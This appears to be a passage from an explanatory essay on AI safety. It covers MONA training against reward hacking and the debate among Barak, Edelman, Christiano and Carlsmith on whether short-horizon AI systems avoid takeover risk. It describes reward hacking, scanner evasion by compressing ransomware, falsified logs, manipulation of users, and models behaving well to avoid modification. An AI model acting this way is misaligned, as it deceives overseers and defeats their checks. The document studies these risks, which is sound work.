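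A follow-up by an independent researcher, Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the exact approval with a learned one. Two models estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour and the probability that it belonged to the hack, and the approval was the difference. Heath compared the best version with data that Google DeepMind had released from its own neural-network agents:

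| Training | Blocks the camera | Delivers one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The figures for exact approval confirm what the original data contain but do not come from a new training run. The last row is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath trained the agent in that row for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and it failed at the task most of the time. An agent that has barely learned to deliver one box is unlikely to have learned the more complicated trick.

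### What MONA costs

MONA prevents agents from learning strategies that the overseer does not understand, including good ones. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move, because a human overseer would have given it a low rating. This would be a pure loss in Go, because the rules define winning exactly. When the reward is imperfect, a high-reward plan that people do not understand may be either brilliant or a hack, and they may be unable to tell which.

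In 2025, people could usually detect and correct the hacks of AI systems, so Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for those systems. They expect hacks to become harder to detect and correct. Suppose a company trains an agent to make money and the agent starts sending ransomware. A scanner detects the malicious code, and the company adds a penalty for each detection. Ordinary training might then teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. With MONA, the agent would gain nothing from compressing the code, because doing so would not make its actions look more useful to the overseer.

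MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into one step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Designers therefore have to make each step small enough that an overseer can judge it and the agent cannot do unacceptable damage within it. Farquhar and colleagues say this may be a severe restriction for a very capable system. They also note that MONA only removes an incentive, so a model that has acquired long-term goals elsewhere in its training may still pursue them.

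### Will short-horizon systems be enough?

If short horizons reduce performance, companies that use them may lose to companies that do not. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that the disadvantage would be small. They call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits, as they can with a bridge design or a program written to meet a specification. Maximising a company's value over the next decade would be a long-term goal. Their short-term systems may therefore take many steps and are not necessarily myopic in the strict sense.

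They accept that somebody may build a powerful AI system with long-term goals, but argue that to take over, it would have to defeat people who have powerful short-term AI systems of their own. They imagine a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing against a company run entirely by AI, and doubt that the AI-run company would have a decisive advantage.

The main reason proponents give for short horizons is that intelligence helps less with distant predictions. A sophisticated model predicts tomorrow's weather far better than a simple rule does, but it has no such advantage for the weather a few months away. Proponents think business and politics are similarly chaotic. As evidence, they cite Swedish army tests in which the future heads of large companies had an average cognitive score of 6.7 and future doctors 7.4, although the executives went on to earn three times as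 much.

Barak and Edelman also argued that training over long horizons is difficult. If each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, only 0.6% of attempts get through 100 steps, so the agent rarely gets a useful signal. This obstacle has turned out smaller than it seemed in 2022, since recent models complete software tasks that take a person about a working week. But people can still check the results of these tasks, and Barak and Edelman expected AI to become good at tasks of that kind.

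Finally, they argued that long-term goals are unlikely to emerge from short-term training unless they help with the short-term objective. They imagined an AI programmer that writes the tests for its own future code. It could write a bad test now, getting a low score, so that it scores higher later, but it has no reason to if training rewards each task separately. The programming experiment with MONA fits this argument. The model learned to write trivial tests when the later reward reinforced them, but not when training scored each step separately.

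Christiano replied that AI would probably have its greatest advantage in short-term work, and that deliberately building narrow systems could postpone serious danger. But he described two ways in which developers might end up with systems that have long-term goals, without wanting them.

One argument begins with an AI system that writes code for a business. The owner can judge the code by reading it and asking the system to explain it, or by running it and seeing how users respond in the first hour. Running it usually gives better results, so competition favours that method. But it also rewards the system for hiding errors, falsifying logs or manipulating users during that hour. If the owner discovers the tampering a week later and trains against it, the system may learn not to tamper, or it may learn to tamper only in ways that nobody will discover within a week. Waiting longer before judging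 the results therefore gives the system a reason to plan further ahead.

Christiano adds that this could happen even without training on the discovered cases. Suppose 5% of systems have long-term goals and behave well for now, while the other 95% take every short-term opportunity to tamper. If each round of checks removes nine-tenths of the tamperers, the share with long-term goals rises to 34% after one round and 84% after two. He guessed there was a 40% chance that tampering would become a significant problem with the methods of the time.

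The second route starts with a system that happens to acquire some long-term goal during training and scores well to avoid being modified. As with models that seek a grader's approval, its behaviour does not reveal this motive, so training on short-term results can't easily select against it. Christiano estimated a roughly 25% chance that this would become a serious problem soon enough to matter and would resist simple fixes.

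He was also unconvinced by the evidence about executives. They are quite intelligent even if they don't have the very highest scores, companies do not select them perfectly, and experience matters too.

Barak answered that companies will judge proposals by measurable progress, such as a faster website, rather than follow an elaborate strategy that nobody can check. He suggested separating training from deployment, so that a system has no stake in what happens to the code it writes in deployment. Another objection was that companies suffer much of the harm when their own AI systems deceive them, so they have reason to fix the cause.

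Christiano expected that companies would divide work among AI systems that check one another, but questioned how long this would remain reliable. He compared the arrangement to a person with no technical knowledge judging arguments between senior engineers who care only about looking good today. People usually handle this by learning over the years whom to trust, but that doesn't work with engineers who don't care how their decisions look later.

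The disagreement therefore depends largely on what developers do when they discover a problem late. MONA resembles Christiano's option of judging the code by reading it. MONA also makes agents less capable, which is one reason a company might choose to judge the code by running it instead.

### Safety research with short-horizon systems

Even if companies eventually train systems with long-term goals, short-horizon systems might first help make those systems safe. Carlsmith thinks much of the necessary safety research does not require long-term goals. A model can write a paper on how neural networks work, run a short experiment, look for bugs in a program or try to break a security measure. People and other AI systems can judge each result soon afterwards.

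Some researchers object that safety will require achieving something ambitious over a long period, which only a powerful AI system with long-term goals could do. Carlsmith replies that recognising a good plan is often easier than inventing one. He imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically within a year but doesn't know how. An AI system whose only goal is a high immediate rating for its advice could suggest each next step. If the person can reliably recognise good steps, the system's best way to earn a high rating is to suggest steps that lead to the person's goal.

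This is approval-directed action again, and it has the same weakness. The system could persuade its user to approve a plan that will not work. But Carlsmith points out that such a plan would not be designed to help the AI take over, because the system optimizes only for the rating.

Carlsmith acknowledges that some safety work may be too hard for people even to check, and that developers may not control their systems' goals well enough to keep them short-term. Someone could also turn a capable short-horizon system into a dangerous long-term planner fairly easily, for example by repeatedly asking it for the next step towards a harmful goal and carrying out the answers. Even if short-horizon systems could do all the necessary research, Carlsmith thinks people might well train systems with long-term goals because they want things such as a more profitable company next year.
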